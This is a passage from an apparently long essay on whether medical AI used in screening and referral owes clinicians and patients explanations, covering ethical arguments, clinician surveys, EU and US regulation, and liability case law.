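Lengerich and colleagues used the same kind of model to examine the rules doctors follow. Many guidelines recommend treatment once a measurement passes a round number. If the treatment works but starts too late, patients just below the cut-off will do worse than they would with treatment, and patients above it may do better than less sick patients below it. The curve of deaths against the measurement will then have a sudden jump, or a peak followed by a fall.

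The additive model separates each measurement's contribution from those of the other recorded risk factors. The researchers then use two statistical tests to look for jumps and peaks in the resulting curves. They test for a jump by checking whether a curve with a break at some value fits the data better than one with a straight line across that value, and for a peak by looking for a point where a rising curve starts to fall. They repeat the analysis on random resamples of the patients to see how uncertain each curve is.

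They applied this to three sets of intensive-care records from one American hospital system, collected over three decades. Blood sodium is a clear example. The healthy range is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, and the risk of death rises above that range, as doctors would expect. But at 150 the risk begins to fall, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards, which suggests that patients with moderately high sodium might benefit from the same attention.

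Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, shows a similar pattern. In the newest records, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and lower among patients with higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Other patterns had weakened. Risk rose steeply with blood urea, another kidney measure, in the oldest records but much less steeply in the newest, probably because treatment had improved and doctors relied less on that single number.

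Here the readable model lets reviewers audit the rule itself, which an ordinary compliance check could not do. Doctors who start treatment at exactly 150 are following the rule, so the log would show no errors, but the curve suggests that 150 may be the wrong threshold. A screening programme could look for similar jumps around its referral cut-off if it also records what happens to the people it doesn't refer.

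The curves can't prove that an earlier start would save lives. Patients on either side of a cut-off may differ in ways the records don't include, and a jump may appear only because few patients have certain values. Dialysis also has risks, so the best cut-off depends on the treatment's harm as well as its benefit, as in Pauker and Kassirer's formula. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies can establish whether the cut-offs cause the excess deaths.

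## Whether clinicians and patients are owed an explanation

In experiments, explanations have improved clinicians' decisions only a little, and not reliably. Doctors might still owe patients an explanation, and developers might owe doctors one. A teacher who fails a student owes her a reason even if doing so doesn't make the marking more accurate, and a doctor who sends a patient for a biopsy may have a similar duty.

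### Two conditions for relying on an output

On Holm's Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque output if the system has been properly tested, whereas on Holm's Explanation View she must also get a post hoc explanation.

Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for some decisions. His argument starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient weigh the options together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation should work better for her than the alternatives. Holm thinks accuracy alone can't justify following the recommendation in such a case. He accepts that validation may be enough where doctor and patient don't need to deliberate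 like this.

Critics object that a post hoc explanation only approximates what the model did. Holm replies that good science also uses approximations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have measured where the gas law becomes inaccurate, while few developers have done the same for their heat maps. Holm concedes that explanations still have to reach the standard of tested scientific models.

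Another position is that clinicians owe reasons for their own decisions, not for the software's output. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* summarises an argument for this by Melissa McCradden, an AI ethics researcher, and Ian Stedman, a lawyer: a reasonable decision rests on all the evidence about a patient, and the AI's output is only one part of it. This works well on a hospital ward, where the doctor also has symptoms, blood tests and a conversation with the patient to consider, but less well in screening. A family doctor who receives a referral message from IDx-DR may have no other evidence about the patient's retina.

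### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument for the Validation View comes from the ethicist Alex John London. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though it is still uncertain why it works. If doctors accept such drugs because they work, London sees no reason to reject an accurate model because nobody can follow its calculation. A less accurate model harms patients by missing more disease or raising more false alarms. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

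London also warns that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back. The theory made sense, but trials eventually showed it was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy is not the same as benefit to patients, and that even very accurate medical AI lacked evidence of benefit. This was a fair criticism of many products, including Epic's first sepsis model. It is weaker for breast screening now that MASAI and ScreenTrustMRI have reported randomised results, though each trial tested one product and neither has shown an effect on deaths.

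Drugs are also more stable than software. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, so a good trial remains informative for decades. Software can behave differently when its surroundings change, as Mia did after the X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen, and developers often update it, as they did during PRAIM. A trial of screening software is therefore evidence about one version on certain machines.

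This is a serious weakness in London's comparison, but it gives little support to the Explanation View. Explaining the result of one mammogram would not have revealed the Aberdeen fault. If software is less stable than a drug, hospitals have to test it more often.

Relying on an opaque diagnosis also differs from prescribing aspirin in what the doctor doesn't know. When she prescribes aspirin, she knows why this patient needs it (he has a headache) but perhaps not how it works. With an opaque diagnosis, she doesn't know the reason for thinking that this patient is ill. Defenders of opaque models answer that human judgement is often opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that people are frequently mistaken about their own reasoning and invent plausible reasons afterwards. A colleague can at least answer questions and take responsibility for a mistake, as Gerdes (2024) notes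 in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*. But if the colleague's answers are also guesses about her own reasoning, the doctor learns less from them than it seems.

Understanding why a model gives a particular score may also matter more for future patients than for the current one. A woman who needs to know whether to have a scan can rely on an accurate score. Researchers who want to prevent breast cancer would like to know which patterns in healthy-looking tissue raise the score, because they might learn from them how the disease begins. They need access to the model and many images to study this, but they don't need every woman to receive an explanation with her result. Any duty to future patients therefore falls more on developers and researchers than on the doctor in the clinic.

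### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a general requirement to explain AI decisions is self-defeating. In his view, the purpose of an explanation is to give people control, since a person who knows the reasons for a decision can accept, challenge or overrule it. To do this, she must be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. If a bank's explanation for refusing a loan includes the applicant's skin colour, she knows the decision was wrong.

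Robbins argues that if people already know which considerations may justify a decision, programmers could write them down as ordinary rules, and nobody would need an opaque model. If people don't know which considerations are acceptable, they can't judge the explanation. He concludes that the requirement to explain should apply to certain decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Decisions that need an explanation, such as refusing a loan, should not be left to opaque models, which can still be useful elsewhere.

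People can know which considerations count and still need an opaque model to find them, so reading an image for a referral doesn't fit the first half of the dilemma. Eye specialists know that haemorrhages and exudates are good reasons to refer a person with diabetes. But they can't write a rule that picks out every haemorrhage from the pixels of a photograph, so IDx-DR uses detectors trained on examples. If the system reported a haemorrhage at a particular place in the left eye, a specialist could look there and check.

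The second half is also too strong, because a doctor can reject a bad reason without a full list of good ones. For example, she knows that the marker in the corner of an X-ray is not evidence of pneumonia. Robbins himself counts clearly irrelevant considerations, such as a person's astrological sign, as inappropriate.

His argument is strongest when a model has found something that doctors didn't know to look for, as may be true of the five-year risk estimate in AISmartDensity. If a heat map for that estimate highlighted a patch of ordinary tissue, a radiologist could not say whether the patch was a good reason for a scan. Researchers could find out only by following many women.

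A referral, though, depends on both the score and a rule that people wrote. A referral is justified when the person's risk is high enough to make another test worthwhile, and the threshold sets how high that is. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. A programme can justify a referral without explaining the score. For example, a doctor in ScreenTrustMRI could tell a woman that her score was in roughly the top 7%, and that scans found cancer in about 64 of every 1,000 women with such scores.

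The woman can check that the programme treated her like everyone else with her score, and an outsider can check the figures. But the justification is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and it applies to a group, so she can't learn from it what in her own breast led to her score.

### Consent to a referral

Gerdes uses the same breast cancer example as Holm and concludes that the patient can't give informed consent without some explanation of the recommendation. That seems right for an operation she can't undo. A referral is a smaller commitment. To decide whether to accept one, she needs to know how likely she is to have the disease, what the next test involves and what could happen if she declines. The programme can tell her all of this from data on earlier patients. The next test will also provide new evidence, which a doctor can discuss with her before anyone suggests surgery.

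Gerdes accepts that explanations matter less when the stakes are low. Her example is an algorithm at a Danish hospital that grades knee arthritis and helps sort patients referred by their family doctors for an MRI scan. For more serious decisions, she wants both tests in real clinics and an explanation that is useful to the particular doctor and patient, even if incomplete.

The consent argument is stronger for people the software clears than for those it refers. A referral leads to a human examination, which can correct the software's mistake. When a system acting alone clears someone, nothing happens until the next screening round, and the person never has a choice to make. A review by Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole. In screening, that objection applies mainly to automated clear results.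 An explanation would help little there, because the system could only report that it had found nothing suspicious. A second reading of some cleared cases would protect these people more.

### The ability to contest a result

A patient may also want to challenge a result. Gerdes describes a right to contest AI diagnoses that Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who named the two views) have proposed. To use this right, a patient would need information on four things:

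- the health data that the system used, and their quality;
- the risk of bias, and what the developers did about it;
- how accurate the system is;
- what part the system played in the decision, and what part people played.

Nearly all of this is system-level transparency. A patient could use it to point out that her record contains the wrong age, or that the developers never tested the software on people like her, without being told how the model produced her score. Ploug and Holm deliberately do not demand information if requiring it would make medical AI impossible to develop or use.

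Gerdes doubts that many patients could use the information. Even a patient who works with data may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether a hospital prepared its data properly, and she would have to study the subject while dealing with a possible illness. Gerdes thinks the list suits hospital managers and other experts who decide whether to buy a system. A simpler right to have a clinician review the case would probably help most patients more. But someone wrongly given the all-clear has no particular reason to ask for a review, so the right would mainly help people who already suspect a mistake.

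### Fairness when care is scarce

In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy matters most if the only aim is to get the greatest benefit from limited resources. But they argue that patients competing for scarce care are also entitled to a fair procedure, and that a procedure nobody can explain is not fair.

Their example is the allocation of livers for transplant. Most countries give priority to the patients most likely to die soon while waiting, and usually calculate that risk from three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses 28 variables, 21 about the recipient and seven about the donor, but a person can still work out how much weight each one carries. Neural networks match organs to patients more accurately, but a person can't work out the weights they use. Programmers can leave out a patient's occupation or address, but some combination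 of medical variables may stand in for them. A patient who dies without a transplant, and his family, could never find out whether that had happened.

London's supporters can reply that inaccuracy is unfair too. If a less accurate system gives a liver to someone whose body soon rejects it, another patient who would have lived for years with that organ may die. Explanations are also not necessarily the best way to find bias. An audit of outcomes exposed the bias in the care-management score.

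Rueda and colleagues don't reject opaque algorithms completely. If there are three livers and three suitable patients, an unexplained ranking of the patients is less troubling because everyone gets a transplant. They also stress the difference between a prediction and a decision. A hospital can use an opaque forecast of survival within an allocation rule that people have debated and published.

Screening programmes also ration care, since few can offer an MRI scan or colonoscopy to everyone who might benefit. Rueda and colleagues cite the philosopher Norman Daniels's account of fairness, which requires decision-makers to publish their reasons and provide a way to revise decisions. A public threshold meets much of this standard because people can read it, argue against it and see that equal scores lead to equal treatment. Publishing it doesn't establish that equal scores mean equal need, so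 the programme also has to check this by comparing groups.

A woman whose score is just below the cut-off for an MRI scan has the strongest claim to an explanation. She knows the rule and her score, but not why the model gave her that score. If the model had misread a scar from an earlier operation, for example, a faithful explanation might help her doctor notice the mistake, while an unfaithful one might persuade them both that the score was right.

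### When a less accurate model helps more patients

Hatherley and colleagues reply that preferring the most accurate model can also be what London calls a "lethal prejudice", because patients benefit only if doctors use the output well. Doctors sometimes ignore good software, especially after they have seen it make a mistake or when they can't see how it works.

Suppose 100 people have a disease, and a doctor decides whether to act on each flag from the software. The figures are invented.

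| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flags the doctor follows | 70% | 90% |
| Sick people referred | 63 | 72 |

The less accurate model leads to nine more correct referrals. The assumption that doctors dismiss good flags is realistic, since radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the alerts. But if the programme automatically refers everyone above the threshold, the opaque model finds 90 cases and the readable model finds 80. The argument depends on how much discretion the rule allows doctors. It also assumes that readable models lead doctors to follow good advice more often than bad advice, and the experiments on explanations provide little evidence of that.

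Someone who holds the Validation View can accommodate the argument by testing the software, the rule and the doctors together. If patients do better with the readable model in that test, the programme should use it. That result would show that the readable model is more useful, but not that patients are owed an explanation even when it makes no difference to their health.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that the choice may be unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can often match opaque ones, especially on data such as age and blood results, where each number already has a meaning. She wants developers to use an opaque model for serious decisions only after showing that no readable model is as accurate. Her demand is sensible because faults such as the asthma effect are easier to find in an equally accurate readable model. The demand helps less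 with scans, although Rudin and a co-author report that some readable image models have lost little accuracy.

### What people say they want

Rueda and colleagues describe two studies that asked the public to choose between accuracy and explanation. In one, people wanted both but tended to give up understanding for accuracy when the AI would allocate scarce treatments. In the other, citizens' juries considered the question in depth, and most jurors preferred accuracy for kidney transplants and explanation for criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues consider explanation indispensable in the kind of case where the public tended to favour accuracy. They reply that a vote can't settle an ethical dispute, but that public opinion still affects whether people will trust a system.

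Clinicians gave quite different answers in three other studies. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed German hospital physicians about a tool that predicts which treatment an incapacitated patient would want.

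| Who answered | What the AI would do | Main answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 British clinicians | Read ECGs | Most did not need to know how it works if it was highly accurate |
| 16 HIV care staff | Predict treatment failure | Reasons were essential for trust, and one participant wanted them mainly when the AI disagreed |
| 400 German physicians | Predict a patient's wishes | Over 70% fully agreed that they wanted to retrace its steps |

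These answers seem to conflict partly because the researchers asked about different things. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as fully understanding every step an algorithm takes to reach its output. Few busy doctors want that, and one in emergency medicine said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". Yet the same clinicians liked coloured ECGs that showed which part of the trace the software had used. A researcher who counts those colours as an explanation could fairly report that the clinicians wanted one.

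The interviews also assumed high accuracy, which current ECG software doesn't offer. Most of the clinicians distrusted that software, and some had learned as students to ignore it. A junior doctor remembered being terrified when a machine labelled an ECG as a heart attack and the doctor could see no sign of one. The doctor might have very much welcomed an explanation.

One clinician in the HIV study described the same need. They would open the explanation if they disagreed with the AI's rating of a patient as high-risk, but probably not if they agreed. That saves time, but if the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the AI's reasons.

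The HIV staff also wanted reasons so that they could act on them. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, the clinic would work on transport first. This is a good reason to want an explanation, but the tool's explanations show only how much each factor contributed to the prediction, and a factor can help predict a bad outcome without causing it. So providing transport might lower the risk by much less than half. The participants saw a static mock-up with made-up risk levels, so their answers may change once they use a working tool.

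The German survey concerned a much more unusual task, working out what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Later tests can usually show whether software was right about an ECG, but nobody can fully check an answer about a patient's wishes, so physicians can't rely on a record of correct answers and have to look at the reasons. The survey's format also made it easy to agree. Physicians rated statements on a five-point scale and could fully agree that they wanted to retrace the software's steps without giving up any accuracy, while the citizens' jurors had to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

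A similar difference may explain the jurors' two answers. People can judge a transplant system partly by how many patients survive. In a criminal court, they also care whether the defendant deserved the decision, and a high accuracy rate doesn't show that for a particular defendant.

Screening is closer to the ECG and transplant cases than to the courtroom, because follow-up tests and later diagnoses eventually reveal most errors. The limited direct evidence fits this. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups and observation. In one of them, 50 Australian women aged 50 to 74 broadly accepted AI in breast screening as long as it performed well and people remained involved. In a Danish survey that Gerdes cites, the public's first priority was having a physician responsible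 for the treatment, and explanation came second.

Kuo and colleagues found that researchers have studied clinicians much more than patients. So less is known about what patients want when they receive a referral letter than about what their doctors want when they read the score.

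## What the law requires

The law doesn't always require an explanation, even when there is a moral duty to give one. It can require a screening programme to provide reasons, tested performance or a person in control. In the European Union, data protection law can entitle a patient to an explanation, but mainly when software has in effect made the decision alone. Medical device law in both the EU and the United States depends more on tested performance. In the United States, some software falls outside device regulation if doctors can review the basis of its advice.

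### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the case behind the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that others made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

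The Court rejected SCHUFA's position and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If producing the score had not counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. The agency would not have owed her one, and the bank generally would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

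The restriction applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has significant effects. Suppose software scores retinal photographs and a booking system sends everyone at or above the threshold to an eye clinic. That is a decision made without human involvement, but it is less certain that its effects are significant. A referral for a painless eye examination may not be significant enough, while a referral for a biopsy or colonoscopy probably is. An all-clear result may have the most serious effect, since a person whose disease the software missed gets no follow-up. The judgment concerned credit, so how it applies to screening is open to interpretation.

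A doctor's signature would not necessarily avoid the restriction if doctors almost always followed the score. But frequent agreement is weaker evidence of deference in screening than in lending, because most people screened are healthy and a radiologist who ignored the software would still agree with nearly all of its clear results. In PRAIM, radiologists read every examination tagged normal and sent only 5% of them to a consensus conference. A court would learn more from whether the doctors had the time, information and authority to decide differently. A rule like the one in MASAI is harder to classify, because the score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but a radiologist always decided whether to recall the patient.

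Where the restriction applies, it prohibits the decision by default, even if the patient hasn't objected. The GDPR allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the programme needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process health data on the ground that they are providing medical care, but that ground isn't enough for a solely automated decision.

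According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a law that authorises such decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. It must also give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. So if a country passed a law allowing software to clear people without a radiologist, that law would also have to address the software's reliability and give patients access to a person.

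### What a patient can ask to be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what information people can demand about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal.

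The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation isn't enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain this even if its calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

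An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures the standard. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

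If a programme automatically refers a woman for a biopsy, part of this duty is easy to meet. The programme can tell her that the software used her mammogram, that her score was 94, and that everyone who scores 90 or above is referred. The explicit rule makes this part of the explanation exact. Explaining why her mammogram scored 94 is harder. A counterfactual works for a blood marker, but telling her that different pixels would have produced a lower score would not help her.

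Many heat maps would not help either, because they don't depend on the trained model and so can't describe the procedure "actually applied". The judgment concerned a credit profile and does not settle what explanation would be enough for a deep network that reads images.

The right also depends on how the programme divides the work between the radiologist and the software. If a radiologist really makes the decision, this part of the GDPR doesn't require the same explanation. A woman whose radiologist accepted a wrong suggestion from the software may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than a woman whom the software referred on its own, even though the same error harmed both.

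### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of AI systems and for "deployers", the organisations that use them. A medical device that contains or consists of AI is generally high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that helps diagnose disease falls into this group.

| Article | What it requires | Main concern | Does it cover screening devices? |
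|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions on the system's purpose, tested accuracy, limits and known risks | Tested performance | Yes |
| 14 | A design that lets people monitor the system, interpret its output and override it | Human control | Yes |
| 26 | Deployers follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Human control | Yes |
| 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Reasons | Usually not |

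Article 13 also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. If the product can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that feature. This doesn't clearly oblige a maker to explain every score. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance in particular groups of people, which would help a hospital whose patients differ from those in the main test.

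Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse an output. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, and the article doesn't explicitly require a clinician to approve each referral. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that awareness of the bias may not be enough.

Article 26 comes closer to requiring the monitoring that would have revealed the fault in Aberdeen. A hospital must inform the maker and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for breast screening because interval cancers may take two or three years to appear.

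Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation only when the system involved is a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices are instead classed as high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I, so screening software falls under Article 86 only if it also has a use that Annex III lists. Those uses include triaging emergency patients and deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A score used to ration MRI scans in a public programme might count as deciding eligibility, but a score used to mark a mammogram as suspicious probably does not.

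Where Article 86 does apply, it is in one way broader than the GDPR, because it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. A patient could ask for an explanation of a doctor's decision if the doctor based it on the system's output and it significantly affected the patient.

Under the original Act, all of the rules would have applied by August 2027. The amending law, described in the White & Case briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

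The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to assess products. It also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection, so the final duties for medical devices could be lighter than the articles suggest. Most AI requirements for machinery will instead come through machinery law, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. In the meantime, makers of screening software must still meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance.

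### The American line between advice and device

In the United States, a law of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, describes how the agency interprets the law. The guidance isn't binding, but the law's four criteria are, and software must meet all of them to be excluded:

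1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Software that reads mammograms, retinal photographs or chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a device even if it explains its output well or marks the suspicious regions. The maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. IDx-DR went through a trial with a pass mark fixed in advance, but later products can often take a shorter route by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which doesn't always require a new clinical trial.

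Two examples in the FDA guidance show how an explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates a program as a device. One program uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether she has a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer) to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent screening. It can stay outside device regulation if the doctor can review the basis of the advice. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the medical record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provide a summary of its performance. The FDA still treats it as a device, because the doctor can't tell which information it used, how independent its test data were, or which variables most influenced the advice.

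So software that doesn't read images comes under FDA oversight if it gives no reasons for its results, but it can still be sold. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving doctors not only the reasons for a patient's result but also the system's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. Much of this is system-level transparency. A maker that provides all of it may never have to show the FDA that the product works.

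The criterion assumes that a doctor who can review the basis of the advice will rely on her own judgement. The experiments on explanations cast doubt on this, because doctors often accepted wrong advice that came with reasons. The FDA also warns of automation bias in its guidance, and says it is worse when urgent action is needed.

Time-critical software can't meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical records. An earlier version of the guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that moving it doesn't change the FDA's overall approach, and that the agency still hasn't specified when a decision counts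 as time-critical.

Software that recommends one option instead of several normally fails the third criterion. In 2026 the FDA announced that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that sorts patients with chronic back pain into conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon. The same program would remain under FDA oversight if it handled back pain after an accident. A referral rule can therefore avoid device regulation if it uses suitable information, the decision isn't urgent and a clinician reviews the result.

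This exclusion does not cover software that directly advises patients. Utah's agreement with Doctronic relaxed state licensing rules, which do not affect the federal definition of a device.

### Model information in health records

Separate federal rules cover software that comes with electronic health records. The US health department's office for health technology added rules on predictive models when it revised its certification programme (ONC, 2024). Developers of certified record systems must give users information about the predictive models they supply, including AI. People often call this information a "model card", but the formal term is "source attributes", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026).

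A model card is a form of system-level transparency. A hospital can use it to learn what a model predicts, which inputs it uses and how its developers tested it. This information would have helped hospitals judge Epic's first sepsis model and the care-management score that predicted cost.

The requirement may disappear. On 29 December 2025, the office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the model-card requirements entirely while keeping other parts of the rule on decision support. It accepted comments until 27 February 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency justified the removal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the government's policy of deregulating AI. The change would take effect as soon as the agency published a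 final rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). Until then, the 2024 requirements apply.

The first reason deserves some weight, because a document can't protect anyone if nobody reads it. But removing the duty would make outside audits harder. The FDA recommends that makers provide similar information for software intended to meet the fourth criterion, but that recommendation doesn't cover every predictive model in a health record. A maker can also choose to have its product regulated as a device instead.

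### Who is liable for a wrong referral

None of these rules fully settles who is liable when a patient is harmed. Courts have decided few cases about clinicians who relied on AI, so most of the relevant case law concerns ordinary medical negligence and defective products.

In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) allows a court to reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. In screening, these cases would usually protect a doctor who follows a well-tested threshold that a national programme has adopted. A doctor who overrides it would need a reason that other responsible doctors could accept. The protection would be much weaker if she followed a low score while ignoring evidence the software didn't have, such as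 a lump she could feel.

Following an accepted cut-off isn't always a defence, because a court can replace a profession's threshold with its own. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, about 1 in 25,000 of whom had the disease. The court held that the doctors should have given the test anyway because it was so cheap and harmless. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, testing at that risk is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding one case outweighs the drawbacks of 24,999 needless tests. Few other American courts have followed the decision.

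Another English case, *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), concerned something very like an escalation rule. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against screeners who had passed abnormal cervical smears as negative. Experts on both sides accepted that a screener should pass a slide only if absolutely confident that it was normal, and otherwise hand it to a more senior colleague. A lower cut-off in screening software serves the same purpose, but its designers knowingly accept that some abnormal cases will be missed. It is unsettled whether a court would hold the software, or the screening programme that chose the cut-off, to the standard of absolute confidence.

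Patients may also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the patient shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. An AI system's opacity could therefore count against its manufacturer. But a missed case is not automatically a defect, since even a good screening test misses some disease.

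In the United States, whether people can sue a device's maker under state law depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims about devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims about a device that reached the market as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices have reached the market this way, so their makers generally lack *Riegel*'s protection.

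Beyond these cases there is mainly commentary. Three American law professors, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, argued in 2019 that doctors are legally safest when they provide the usual standard of care, and so have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But if following the software's threshold becomes the usual standard of care, a doctor who doubts a score may have a legal reason to go along with it.
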